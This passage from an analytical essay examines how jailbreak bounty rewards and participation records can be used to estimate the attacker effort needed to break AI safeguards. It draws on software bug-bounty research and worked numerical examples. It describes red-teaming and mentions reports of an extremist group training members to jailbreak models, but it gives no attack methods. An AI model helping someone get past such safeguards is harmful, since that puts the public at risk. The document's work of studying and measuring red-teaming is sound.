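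Ozment's *Bug Auctions* describes a simple market of this kind, in which the producer gives testers free access to the software and pays a fixed reward for each unique flaw, both before and after release. Schechter's proposal lets the reward vary over time. Suppose a company offers $10,000 and receives no reports, then raises the offer to $20,000 and soon receives one. If testers knew about both offers and started work only when it paid, the higher offer probably made the search worthwhile. If a $100,000 reward for another product went unclaimed under the same conditions, that product would seem harder to break.

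A jailbreak bounty's reward can be converted into hours of work. A tester who values her time at $100 an hour would work for a $35,000 reward only if she expected to succeed within 350 hours. The search isn't worth her time whether a jailbreak takes 400 hours on average or 4,000. If most skilled testers reason as she does, evaluators can't tell from an unclaimed reward which average is correct.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system. A $35,000 reward would pay someone who needed that long only about $20 an hour, and they could probably earn more elsewhere. A developer who wants evidence about efforts of this size has to offer much more or pay people for their time whether or not they succeed.

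A reward can also test less effort if testers doubt they will be paid. If a tester thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will accept her jailbreak and pay in full, the limit falls from 350 hours to 175. Grading by a hidden rubric may therefore weaken the evidence even if the developer always grades fairly. Publishing a clear standard would make the same reward worth more to participants.

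Competition for a single prize can also deter testers. Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to learn a system before she has any chance of success. If her time is worth $100 an hour, that costs her $4,000. With nine equally good rivals, her one-in-ten chance of winning a $25,000 prize is worth only $2,500, so she would do better not to enter. Paying for every novel jailbreak, as Anthropic does, reduces this problem, though a participant still earns nothing if someone else reports the same method first.

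Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 to $35,000 in less than two years, and OpenAI's doubled in 2026. The effort a jailbreak takes did not necessarily rise by the same proportion, because the companies chose the amounts themselves and also changed the models, questions and rules. Ozment treats Schechter's market as a kind of auction and uses auction theory to improve it, but also identifies fundamental problems with the concept.

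Bounty prices are least informative about attackers who don't want money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them build weapons and plan attacks. Such a group might work for far more hours than a reward could pay for and would have no reason to report a success. A hobbyist might also keep going long after the money stopped being worth the effort. At best, a reward shows how much an outsider must be paid to find and report a jailbreak.

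### Evidence from software bounties

Software bounties have run for longer than those for AI safeguards, and researchers have studied how reports change as a programme ages. Maillart and colleagues, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), found that a security researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly. Security researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to new programmes, where the easy flaws are still available.

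The number of reports can fall because flaws have become harder to find or because researchers have left. Suppose a jailbreak bounty receives eight valid reports in its first month and two in its sixth. If participants worked 800 hours in the first month and 200 in the sixth, the effort per report is still 100 hours. If they worked 800 hours in both months, it has risen to 400 hours. A developer who saw only the number of reports might claim a fourfold improvement in either case.

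AI companies release new models often, so jailbreak researchers always have other models to work on. When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, some researchers may have left Anthropic's programme in the hope of a larger payment. If so, a drop in reports to Anthropic that month would be poor evidence that its classifiers had improved. This is speculation, since neither company publishes monthly participation figures, but it shows why a developer needs to know what its competitors are offering.

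The steady success rate in Gray Swan's contest is compatible with the findings on software. A software company usually repairs each flaw and pays for it only once, so the easy ones run out. In the contest, participants could reuse a successful template in other scenarios and against other models, and they had only a few weeks in which to run out of ideas. A jailbreak bounty that pays only for novel methods, with repairs in between, is more like a software bounty.

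The software studies provide no ready-made method for turning bounty results into a measure of security. More than 25 years after Netscape launched its bounty programme, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* describes even the benefits of such programmes as hard to quantify. AI developers can observe participants' work more easily than browser companies can, because participants usually have to attack a model on the developer's servers, where their activity can be logged. A browser company may never learn that someone looked for flaws, because people can do that on their own computers.

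### Records a developer needs

To estimate attacker effort from a bounty, a developer needs much more than a list of payments. Besides who the testers were and what tools and feedback they had, which any hours figure requires, she should record:

- the hours and attempts of every participant, including those who found nothing, and why each one stopped
- the version of the model and safeguards they attacked at each date
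- every success, including duplicates, rejected reports and successes that nobody reported
- the rules and reward in force at each date.

Suppose participants in the made-up bounty work 900 hours and the developer pays for three novel jailbreaks. A fourth participant independently finds one of the same methods and, according to the logs, a fifth uses a working jailbreak but never reports it. Counting only the paid reports gives 300 hours per success, with a 95% lower bound of about 116 hours. Counting all five successes gives 180 hours, with a lower bound of about 86. The second estimate is the right measure of attacker effort, because a duplicate shows that another person could break the same safeguards, even though it gives the developer nothing new to repair.

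This calculation requires the safeguards to stay the same. If she repaired them after the first 300 hours, she should analyse the hours before and after the repair separately, even though each estimate will then be based on fewer successes. Combining them could hide whether the repair improved the safeguards or made them worse.

The bounty's 180 hours per success also isn't directly comparable with the 118 hours from January, because the testers and conditions differ. To make the results easier to compare, she could pay some of the January testers by the hour to attack the system again under the bounty's rules, and record their hours and successes separately.
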